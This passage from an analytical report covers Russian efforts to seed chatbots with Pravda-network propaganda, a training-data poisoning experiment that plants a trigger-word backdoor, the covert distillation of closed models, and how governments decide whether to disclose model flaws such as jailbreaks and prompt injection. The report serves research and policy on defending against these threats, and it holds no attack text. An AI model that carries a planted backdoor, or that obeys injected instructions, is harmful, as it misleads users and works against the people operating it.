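Most of the debate concerns a group of websites called the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network began in April 2022 and has about 150 sites in dozens of languages. They republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and put out roughly 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people visit them, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

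The American Sunlight Project thought the sites were so hard for people to use that their intended audience was probably software. Its researchers were more cautious in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, where they wrote of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots. Alternatively, someone may be paying the operator by the article without checking whether anyone reads the articles.

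The French agency Viginum, which monitors foreign disinformation, attributes the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The evidence that the Russian state directs the network is weaker. TigerWeb's owner used to work for a company that built websites for the Russian-backed Crimean government, and the network's sites spread the Kremlin's views. Viginum called TigerWeb "a Russian actor" promoting Russian interests, but that description does not establish that the Kremlin gave it orders.

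Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on a separate operation, based on documents leaked from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under American, British and EU sanctions. The documents describe plans for reference websites for AI developers to scrape and more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. A sanctioned Kremlin communications official appears in the leaked chats under an alias. If the documents are genuine, they connect the seeding of AI systems to the Russian state more directly than any public evidence about Pravda does. But they describe plans, and a contractor with quotas has reason to exaggerate its results.

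### Two audits, two answers

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It prompted them about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a request from someone trying to produce misinformation.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots that April and got very different results. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard, five were based on obscure stories found on Pravda sites, and three were about well-known claims that the media had already debunked. They entered each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern.

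| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tested | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated the false claim | About 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |
| Did the prompts include requests to produce misinformation? | Yes, a third of them | Only among those taken from NewsGuard, if at all |
| Did repeating a claim with a caution count? | Yes | Only if the answer confirmed the claim |

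The rates at which chatbots repeated falsehoods differ nearly sevenfold across the studies, but the rates at which they linked to Pravda differ much less. The studies therefore mostly agree that chatbots sometimes find these sites, but disagree about how often chatbots endorse the content.

NewsGuard's prompts explain part of the gap. *Fact check* (Walter and Muros, 2025) reports that NewsGuard put the error rate at about 16% for neutral and leading questions. Requests to produce misinformation therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the false answers if the 16% is a share of the answers to those questions, or about half if it is a share of all 450 answers. A chatbot that writes a false article on request has failed a safety test, but that doesn't show that Pravda influenced it.

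The audit also lacked a comparison with false claims that Pravda had not spread. NewsGuard's January 2025 study provides a rough one, in which chatbots confirmed slightly more than a quarter of false claims of all kinds across seven languages. On that evidence, chatbots confirmed Pravda's claims only moderately more often than false claims in general. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in the subject, since it launched a service to protect AI companies from such propaganda four days after publishing the audit (NewsGuard, 2025).

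Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links in models' answers to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to NewsGuard's narrow questions or the researchers' own obscure ones, and none were responses to questions about widely debunked claims. Only four of the 34 used the links to support a falsehood. The researchers argue that links would also have appeared in answers about well-known subjects if Pravda had influenced the models broadly.

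Their explanation fits the numbers, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. Every invented story starts in a data void, because no reliable outlet has covered an event that didn't happen. Someone who invents a story and posts it on 150 sites both creates the void and fills it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but think Pravda isn't doing so, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject.

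Both audits mainly provide evidence about live search. In NewsGuard's audit, published on March 6, 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20. Two weeks is too short for a developer to train and release a new model, so the chatbot must have found the article by searching. Neither audit shows whether Pravda's articles have changed any model's weights.

### Results since 2025

Later studies also produced widely varying rates, partly because researchers chose different questions. In November 2025, UTS (2025) described an informal test in which ChatGPT and Copilot correctly rejected two of the claims from NewsGuard's audit and linked to fact-checks, which were available by then.

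GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) examines two models' answers on topics chosen because they lacked mainstream coverage. The models repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. This shows how badly chatbots can perform in such data voids, but not how often users encounter them. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots using claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet. About one in six of 3,000 answers supported or amplified those claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

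The best evidence on scale comes from *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga. In 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, AI assistants cited sources that hostile states owned or influenced in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones, though a citation is not necessarily an endorsement. The rate did not rise before the election, although a campaign targeting the vote might have been expected to raise it. The researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources.

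The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. The estimate combines survey results, population figures and Google search trends, so it is only a rough guess.

Developers can block known sites from search and remove them from training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions, and believed they were the first to filter Russian state propaganda in this way. A blocklist doesn't cover new domains or other sites that repeat the same claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reported that Wikipedia articles and notes on X have cited Pravda pages. Pravda's claims can therefore reach a model through sites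 that few developers would block.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Pravda's output is tiny compared with the whole web, but an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that, for one kind of attack, a tiny share of the training data can be enough to affect a model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

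They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, then a made-up trigger word, then several hundred random words and word fragments. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which the 250 documents made up 420,000, or 0.00016%. For the smallest model they made up 0.0035%, about 20 times as large a share, but the attack needed the same number of documents for both. Its success seems to depend on how many times the trigger and gibberish appear together in the training data, not on how much other text the data contains.

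The Pravda network publishes 250 articles in about 35 minutes, at the American Sunlight Project's estimated rate. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* implies that 250 articles could make a chatbot repeat a false story, but the experiment doesn't show this. Its trigger word was meaningless, so nothing else in the training data contradicted the poisoned documents, whereas a false claim about Ukraine's president has to compete with thousands of accurate articles about him. Propaganda would probably need far more documents on a well-covered subject, and perhaps not many on a subject with little other coverage, but the experiment tested neither.

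It also leaves open whether the result applies to today's much larger commercial models and whether a backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting the documents into the training data. An attacker who knew that a developer would use a particular page could simply make that page longer. The argument is sound because developers discard much of what they collect, though Anthropic does have an interest in reassuring customers. A state would have an advantage if it could plant text in sources that developers trust.

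In August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, warned the Chinese public that poisoned data could harm finance, medicine and public order. It said that false text making up 0.01% of a training set could raise a model's harmful output by 11.2%. In the largest dataset above, 0.01% would be 26 million tokens, about 60 times as much text as the 250 documents. The two results don't conflict, because the ministry was describing a general change in a model's answers, not a response to a secret trigger. The warning shows that Chinese officials are concerned about poisoning, but not that a foreign state has poisoned a Chinese model.

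### How one model learns from another

Malicious distillation takes information out of a model instead of putting it in. When the copier trains its own model on the original's answers, the training reduces this sum for each one:

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, the y's are the words of the original model's answer, and p is the probability that the copier's model gives each word, given the earlier ones. If the copier's model gives the next word a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.7, the word adds only 0.36. After training on many such answers, the copier's model begins to solve similar problems in ways that resemble the original model's.

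Copiers especially want a model's written reasoning. The answer to a maths problem might be a single number, while the reasoning might run to 500 words and contain every step. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* explains that developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, which is difficult and needs a lot of data. Copying the results saves much of that work.

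A model trained by distillation may also learn another model's skills without its safeguards, because whoever copies the original has little reason to collect its refusals along with its helpful answers.

Distillation is common and usually legitimate. Companies distil their own large models into smaller ones for phones, and many developers accept distillation of models with downloadable weights. The dispute is about closed models whose owners forbid it.

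### Why providers struggle to detect it

A copier's individual questions can look like those of an ordinary customer. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. Each account averaged about 670 messages, or seven or eight a day if the activity lasted three months, which is less than many programmers use Claude.

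Providers look for patterns across accounts to detect model copying. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and for cheap subscriptions that generate as much traffic as a large company would. A small firm whose staff share a subscription could also be flagged.

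Copiers can also spread their requests over several cloud services and resellers. According to the agencies, Chinese companies use a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. A provider that sees only a quarter of the traffic may not notice anything unusual, so the agencies want providers to compare records.

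Even that wouldn't help when a copier buys conversations that other people have already had with a chatbot, because the provider would see only real customers asking real questions. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this method as much harder to stop than direct querying.

The agencies' most unusual advice is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training. This is data poisoning used as a defence. It could work, although the agencies say that copiers already test answers for such changes. Mistakes would be serious, because an honest customer might get worse answers without knowing why. If a provider had 10 million honest customers and wrongly suspected 1 in 1,000, it would give altered answers to 10,000 of them.

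### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, OpenAI told lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to replicate its models, and Anthropic made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in 'industrial-scale' campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, blamed foreign entities "primarily based in China" and described tens of thousands of surrogate accounts. He did not name specific Chinese models.

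In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The advisory lists the American models each company used and often the abilities it wanted. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. MiniMax allegedly used prompt injection to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, respond as though it were a MiniMax product.

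This is far more detail about attackers than the agencies' joint guidance on AI security contains. But the agencies published no account records or sample messages, so outsiders can't check the claims. Some details also look wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek took data from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in early 2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may have mixed up data for the original models with data for later versions. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download, so using it was probably not an attack.

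The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, which is harder to accept than the claim that distillation happened. Souly and colleagues used 260 billion tokens to train a fairly small research model, so a few billion tokens of copied answers can't be most of what a leading model learns from. They could still matter a lot in the last stages of training, where developers use smaller amounts of higher-quality data. According to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*, some American researchers, including OpenAI executive Dean Ball, think distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but isn't the main reason for their recent progress.

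DeepSeek did not immediately respond to CNN's request for comment in April. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that China opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies" and that its progress came from its own effort and international cooperation. After the September advisory, Beijing threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI. Neither the embassy's statement nor Beijing's threat addressed the specific allegations.

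The case against the companies is fairly strong, because developers can see their own traffic and the agencies made similar accusations. But the two sets of accusations may not be fully independent, since the agencies may have relied on the developers' records. The developers also benefit when customers distrust cheaper Chinese rivals. The case against the Chinese state is much weaker, because the agencies say only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know what companies are doing without ordering it, paying for it or receiving the results.

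### The American response

In April the White House promised to share information about distillation attempts with American companies and help them develop common defences. NSPM-11 turned part of that promise into an order in June, and the September advisory was the first detailed public result. Sharing information works well against distillation because a company that finds a proxy service can give other companies the service's network addresses to block.

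Foreign actors who copy models are hard to punish. Some legal specialists doubt that distillation alone is theft, because a model's answers may not count as intellectual property and the copier trains another model on them but does not republish them. Companies could sue for breach of their terms of service, but they would struggle to prove who was behind a chain of foreign resellers.

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when distillation became theft. American companies need an export licence to supply certain goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Listing a Chinese developer could make it harder for it to get American technology, but wouldn't stop it from asking Claude questions through a proxy. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies warned in a July open letter that sweeping restrictions could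 also harm legitimate distillation. The September advisory announced no sanctions.

On November 5, 2026, the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force under two senior officials, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's job as protecting American AI from foreign states, state-sponsored groups, international criminal organisations and fraudsters. The remit doesn't mention distillation but could cover it, since prosecutors might be able to treat false accounts as fraud even if the model's answers aren't property. Prosecutors probably couldn't reach the executives of a Chinese AI company, so resellers with staff or bank accounts in the United States would be more realistic targets.

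The task force seems less suited to countering propaganda. Publishing a false article is usually legal in the United States, and the Pravda network doesn't need fraudulent accounts to publish pages that chatbots can find.

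## Deciding whether to disclose a flaw

In September 2026 the NSA told American developers how Chinese companies were copying their models. A flaw that the NSA could use itself would have presented a harder choice. Suppose its analysts discover a phrase that makes several language models, American and Chinese, obey whoever sends it. The NSA could warn the American developers, or it could keep the phrase secret and use it to spy on organisations that run the Chinese models. Keeping it secret would leave the American models open to anyone else who discovers the phrase.

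Signals intelligence agencies have long had to decide whether to disclose flaws they find in ordinary software. The United States and Britain each have an equities process, in which the parts of government with a stake in the decision argue over it.

### Attackers and defenders at the NSA

Until 2016 the NSA kept its spies and its security specialists in separate directorates. That February it confirmed that it would combine them over two years, in a reorganisation known as NSA21. Its director, Michael Rogers, said this would "consolidate capabilities and talents", according to Fortune's *National Security Agency Overhauling Spy Operations* (2016).

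The Cipher Brief's *National Security Agency Plans Major Reorganization* gives arguments for and against combining the NSA's hackers and defenders. Supporters expected the two groups to learn from each other because they use the same techniques. Critics worried that technology companies, which already distrusted the NSA's hacking, would be less willing to work with its defenders. Both arguments apply to AI. Someone who has built adversarial patches will probably give better advice on resisting them, but a developer who tells the NSA about a weakness in its model can't be sure that the agency won't exploit it against the model's foreign users.

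The merger didn't last in its original form. In 2019 the NSA created a Cybersecurity Directorate to give companies and other agencies more information about foreign threats (Matishak, 2026: *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit*). In July 2026 the agency revived the name Tailored Access Operations (TAO) for the unit that breaks into foreign computer networks. NSA21 had absorbed the original TAO into broader directorates, and a former employee complained that it had separated the people who write hacking tools from the people who use them (Matishak, 2026: *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit*).

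A much larger reorganisation followed in September. The Washington Post reported it first, and Matishak (2026) described it from his own anonymous sources in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, is replacing its directorates with five centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the change would probably begin in October. A former official told Matishak that the centres should be fully working by January.

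Matishak's sources expected TAO to join the global intelligence centre, which would put the hackers and the cybersecurity staff under different chiefs again. The AI centre's job is less clear. It might use AI to sort intercepted messages, protect American models, attack foreign ones, or do all of these. The sources also didn't know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA put its AI security staff in 2023. If those staff move to the AI centre and it also attacks foreign models, companies will have the same reason for distrust as in 2016.

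Separating the government's hackers from its defenders may reassure companies, but it doesn't settle what happens to a flaw that the hackers want to use and the defenders want to fix. If anything, it makes an agreed procedure more important, because hackers who never meet the defenders are less likely to tell them about a flaw.

### EternalBlue

The best-known flaw that a government kept secret and then lost control of was in the file-sharing software of Microsoft Windows. The NSA had built a tool, EternalBlue, that used the flaw to take over computers. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising hacking tools stolen from the agency. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned the company, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue the following month.

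In May, WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, used EternalBlue to spread between computers. Matishak reported that it infected 200,000 organisations in 150 countries. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded that governments should report flaws to the companies that can fix them, rather than "stockpile, sell, or exploit them", Tech Monitor reported.

The NSA had to worry about theft as well as another researcher finding the same flaw. The thieves took a finished tool, so they didn't have to build one. Even for ordinary software, disclosing a flaw prevents only part of the harm. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had released a patch, because many owners hadn't installed it.

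A leaked attack on a machine learning model might do less damage than a leaked software exploit. A printed pattern that fools a drone doesn't copy itself, and it may stop working when the drone's owner retrains the model. The closest equivalent to WannaCry would be a prompt injection that makes each hijacked email assistant forward the malicious message to everyone in the address book.

How quickly a flaw can be repaired depends on where the model runs. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent in a day because the product runs on OpenAI's servers. If thousands of organisations have downloaded a model, each has to act, as Windows users did in 2017, and there may be no patch to install.

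### The American process

The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose a flaw. According to EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, the VEP has existed in some form since 2008, but the government released its rules, heavily redacted, only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them in 2014. The White House published a new charter on November 15, 2017, six months after the WannaCry ransomware attack.

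Under the charter, a flaw goes through these steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw checks that it is newly discovered and not publicly known. It sends the flaw to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Any agency with a stake has five business days to agree or object.
3. If agencies disagree, their specialists try to reach a compromise.
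4. The Equities Review Board decides by consensus, or by a vote if it can't reach one.
5. An agency that objects to the result can appeal to the White House.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the vendor, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

Ten bodies sit on the board: the departments of State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and Defense, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. Commerce's seat matters for AI because CAISI is part of that department.

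The charter sets out four groups of criteria. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find and exploit the flaw, and whether the vendor can fix it. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. It also considers how the decision would affect relations with companies and other countries.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of TAO, defended the government's right to keep some flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his argument that the government needs them against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

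Some flaws never reach the board because the charter makes exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at the EFF, objected in Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* that agencies often get flaws under non-disclosure agreements. A seller could therefore keep a flaw out of the process by insisting on such an agreement. A broker selling a universal jailbreak could do the same.

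The redacted earlier policy, which EFF (2015) published, also exempted flaws discovered in open, unclassified research with federal funding from the process, although the researchers' sponsor had to notify the secretariat. GARD's open research would have qualified, but SABER's classified work would not. If SABER's red team finds an unknown weakness in a commercial vision model, the government would have to decide whether to disclose it.

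### The British process

GCHQ published its process in November 2018. Ian Levy, then technical director of the NCSC, wrote that "our default is to tell the vendor and have them fix it". As Tech Monitor describes the process, three bodies handle the flaws that GCHQ finds:

1. The Equities Technical Panel, made up of specialists from the intelligence agencies and the NCSC, assesses the flaw.
2. The GCHQ Equity Board brings in other departments when it needs them. Its chair is a senior civil servant, usually from the NCSC.
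3. The Equities Oversight Committee, under the NCSC's chief executive, checks that the process is working and advises the chief executive on decisions that the board has passed up.

Officials consider whether there is a practical way to get the flaw fixed, what intelligence they would lose by disclosing it, and how much damage it could do if they kept it secret. Part of judging the damage is asking whether users could protect themselves without a patch, for example by changing their settings. Officials review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

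Britain gives its defenders more control than the United States does, because the NCSC usually chairs the board and always chairs the oversight committee. However, the NCSC is part of GCHQ. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* notes that only government bodies make the decision in both countries. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, complained in *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process* that Britain's decision-makers came almost entirely from the intelligence agencies, and asked that companies and non-governmental organisations be given seats.

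Levy replied to such critics that separating the NCSC from GCHQ would make matters worse. Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* quotes him as writing that the intelligence agencies would still look for flaws, and that the NCSC would be less likely to see them or have a say. That is a good reason for defenders to have a place inside the agency, but it doesn't explain why nobody outside government should have one.

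An outside inspector, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, whose office is called IPCO, oversees how Britain's GCHQ decides whether to disclose flaws. The commissioner took on this role at the request of GCHQ's director, and regulations gave it a legal basis from December 8, 2022, according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*. Inspectors who visited GCHQ twice in 2019 saw careful, evidence-based decisions about individual flaws but questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of its decisions over time, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*.

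If an agency keeps 20 flaws and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 64%. The combined risk could therefore be too high even if each decision to keep a flaw looked reasonable. In the National Cryptologic Foundation's article, a former GCHQ director claims that Britain discloses over 90% of the flaws it finds. This is less reassuring than it sounds for the same reason, and the flaws it keeps may be the most dangerous, since those are often the most useful for spying.

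### Do the rules cover a trained model?

Neither text refers to machine learning, but both are broad enough to include it. The American charter defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in an information system or its components, and a model is a component of the product that contains it. IPCO describes the British process more broadly, as covering flaws "found in technology".

A trojan in a commercial model would fit most easily. It is a specific defect, the vendor probably doesn't know about it, and the vendor can replace the model. An evasion attack or a jailbreak is harder to classify under the American charter, for three reasons:

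- A flaw must not be publicly known. Everyone in the field knows that image recognisers can be fooled and chatbots jailbroken. An official could call a new pattern one more example of a known weakness, even if nobody has seen that pattern before.
- The charter leaves out the misuse of a product's ordinary features, and the discovery that a product has no security by design. Language models have no separate channel for commands, so an official could argue that prompt injection belongs in one of these categories.
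- The process assumes a vendor that the government is willing to tell. The vendor of an enemy's targeting system is the enemy. The flaw concerns the board only if the attack also works on models that Americans use, and an agency that never checks may not realise that it has anything to submit.

The British criteria don't obviously create the first two problems, but they do assume that flaws can be repaired, since several of the questions are about patches. If a weakness comes from how a model learned, officials would have to answer most of these questions with "none available", which could make them more likely to keep the weakness secret.

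The U.S. government may want AI flaws handled within its normal procedures. In June 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, which directed the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence to include AI software vulnerabilities in their existing vulnerability management systems by November 1 of that year. The order doesn't mention the VEP, so it doesn't settle whether the board now considers AI flaws.

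There appears to be no public case of either government putting a flaw in a trained model through its equities process. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because governments seldom reveal which flaws they have considered. The private reports that CAISI and UK AISI send to developers are not examples of this process, since the institutes look for flaws in order to get them fixed.

### An illustration in numbers

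A simple model shows how the difficulty of repair changes the decision. It is only an illustration, and all of its figures are invented. It uses four quantities:

- G is what the agency gains by keeping the flaw and using it.
- L is the harm to the agency's own side if hostile attackers have the flaw and nobody has repaired anything.
- r is the chance that attackers discover a flaw the agency has kept.
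- f is the fraction of the harm that repairs prevent after disclosure.

If the agency keeps the flaw, it expects G − rL. If it publishes the flaw, it gives up G, and every attacker learns of the flaw, but repairs reduce the harm. The result is −(1 − f)L. Keeping the flaw is better when

G > L(r + f − 1)

Let G be 10 and L be 40. An ordinary software bug might have an f of 0.9. If r is 0.3, the right-hand side is 40 × 0.2 = 8, so keeping the flaw secret is slightly better. If r is 0.5, the right-hand side is 16, so publishing is better.

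If f is only 0.3 for a weakness in a trained model and r is 0.5, the right-hand side is −8. Keeping the flaw secret is then better even if the agency gains nothing from it, because publication would tell attackers about a flaw that defenders mostly can't repair.

That conclusion depends on publication being the only alternative to secrecy. The agency could instead tell the developer privately. If the developer keeps the secret, the chance that attackers discover the flaw is still only r, and repairs reduce the harm if they do. The result is −r(1 − f)L.

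| | Keep | Publish | Tell only the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.9, r = 0.3 | −2 | −4 | −1.2 |
| f = 0.9, r = 0.5 | −10 | −4 | −2 |
| f = 0.3, r = 0.5 | −10 | −28 | −14 |

Private disclosure is the best choice in both software cases. For the weakness that is hard to repair, keeping it secret scores slightly higher than private disclosure, and both score far higher than publication. If G were 5 instead of 10, keeping it secret would score −15 and private disclosure would be the best choice.

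### How far to trust the sums

The model assumes that the agency loses all of G when it discloses a flaw. But if American developers can repair only 30% of the harm, foreign developers may do no better, so the agency's attack would still work on most of its targets. If the agency keeps 70% of G after telling the developer, the bottom-right figure in the table rises from −14 to −7, which is better than −10. The difficulty of repair is therefore a good reason not to publish a flaw, but a poor reason to keep it from the developer.

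The value of f may also depend on disclosure itself, which can lead someone to find a repair. In the third case, publication becomes the better choice once f rises above 0.75. The history of the field gives mixed support for expecting such a rise. Researchers have published attacks on neural networks since 2013 without finding a general defence, but a single reported jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Limiting what a hijacked agent can access also reduces the harm without fixing the model, so f can be fairly high for an agent even if it is low for an image recogniser in a drone.

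The chance of rediscovery, r, grows with time. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding a flaw each year, r is 34% after four years and 41% after five. In the software case, publication becomes the better choice once r passes 0.35, so an agency that was right to keep the flaw secret at first would do better to publish it by the fifth year. This is the main reason for the yearly reviews. The estimate of r should also include the chance of theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue.

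Because attacks can transfer between models, a flaw in a model may be more likely to be rediscovered than one in an ordinary program. An agency might think it alone has studied a closed system while students are finding the same attack on an open one.

Transferability also determines L. If an attack works only on the enemy's model, L is close to zero and the agency has no defensive reason to disclose. If the attack has a 50% chance of working on American models too, the expected L falls from 40 to 20. With f at 0.9 and r at 0.5, keeping the flaw then becomes better than publishing it, because G is 10 and the right-hand side is 8. An agency should therefore try the attack on American models before deciding. The test would be quick compared with the years the agency might keep the flaw, but the people who run those models may lack the clearance to be told the reason for the test.

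The government might also protect itself without telling anyone else. An emergency directive from the NSA, for example, would reduce L for national security systems but not for hospitals and banks. A board that counted only the government's losses would keep too many flaws secret. The civilian departments on the American board are some protection against this, if they understand the flaw well enough to argue for disclosure.

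### Reporting AI flaws from outside government

Most people who find flaws in commercial models work outside government. They have no equities process to follow and often no clear way to report a flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and other specialists in software security, machine learning and law, proposes standard report forms, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, legal protection for researchers, and a better way to pass reports to every developer affected.

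Ordinary software already has a public catalogue of flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number and lists the affected versions so that owners can check whether their software is affected. Several groups have proposed extending such catalogues to AI or building separate ones for it.

One objection is that models don't fit the format. A software flaw is either present in a version or absent, whereas an attack on a model may work 11% of the time, work on six companies' models, and stop working on one of them after an unannounced update. A useful entry would have to record the success rate, the number of attempts, the access the attacker needed, and the date of the test. It might also be better to list types of attack than individual prompts, because attackers can produce many variations of one jailbreak.

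Critics also fear that a catalogue would teach attackers how to exploit the flaws it lists. Supporters can point to the test institutes' findings, which developers publish without the exact method. But an entry without the method is less useful to other developers, who need it to test their own models and would have to get it through a restricted channel.

Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise between secrecy and publication. Whoever finds the flaw tells the developer, waits for an agreed period, often 90 days, and then publishes. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages of its training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published at the end of November.

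The 90-day deadline is meant to stop companies from ignoring reports. It works less well when nobody knows how to fix the flaw, because when the deadline passes the finder must either publish an attack that still works or stay silent. A sensible response is to judge the developer on the steps it can take, such as blocking the known attack, warning customers and limiting what an agent can access. The finder could also describe the general weakness publicly and withhold the working attack.

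Someone who finds a flaw that transfers between models may have to contact a dozen companies, some of them abroad. Longpre and his co-authors therefore favoured shared arrangements for distributing reports. A central office could distribute them quickly, but it would also hold working attacks on unrepaired flaws, which thieves would want as much as they wanted the NSA's tools.

Companies would also worry about who else could read the reports, especially if a government ran the office. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to a ministry within two days, and Western analysts suspect that Chinese intelligence services use those flaws. An American office would need a firm rule that agencies may not keep or exploit a flaw reported for repair, because without one researchers might reasonably choose not to report flaws to anyone.

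Developers' terms of use generally forbid attempts to defeat safeguards, so researchers who test them risk losing their accounts or being sued. A safe harbour is a legal protection in which the company promises not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find.

One objection to protecting researchers is that criminals would claim to be researchers too. A company copying a model could make the same claim to explain why it sent thousands of odd questions. Developers can reduce this risk by making researchers register beforehand, limiting how many requests they send, and protecting only those who report promptly and harm no real person. OpenAI already gives vetted security researchers more freedom. But a developer that vets researchers chooses who may examine its product, and could leave out its harshest critics. An independent body could do the vetting instead, although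 for biological weapons even an honest researcher might end up with information that nobody wants spread.

These proposals would not require an intelligence agency to reveal anything, but they would give it more reason to disclose flaws, because its secrets are more likely to come out when more people are looking for flaws and reporting them. In the software example above, raising r from 0.3 to 0.5 was enough to make publication better than secrecy. Clear reporting channels would also make it easier to tell every affected developer privately, which weakens the case for keeping a hard-to-repair flaw secret more than any other option does.

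## Secrecy about government test results

Private researchers who find a flaw in a model mainly have to decide whom to tell. Government testers also control the test questions, the scores and the rules for judging them, and can publish or classify each separately. In 2025 CAISI published a fair amount of this material. In 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments, and the government built a new testing scheme whose rules are secret.

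### What Executive Order 14409 measures

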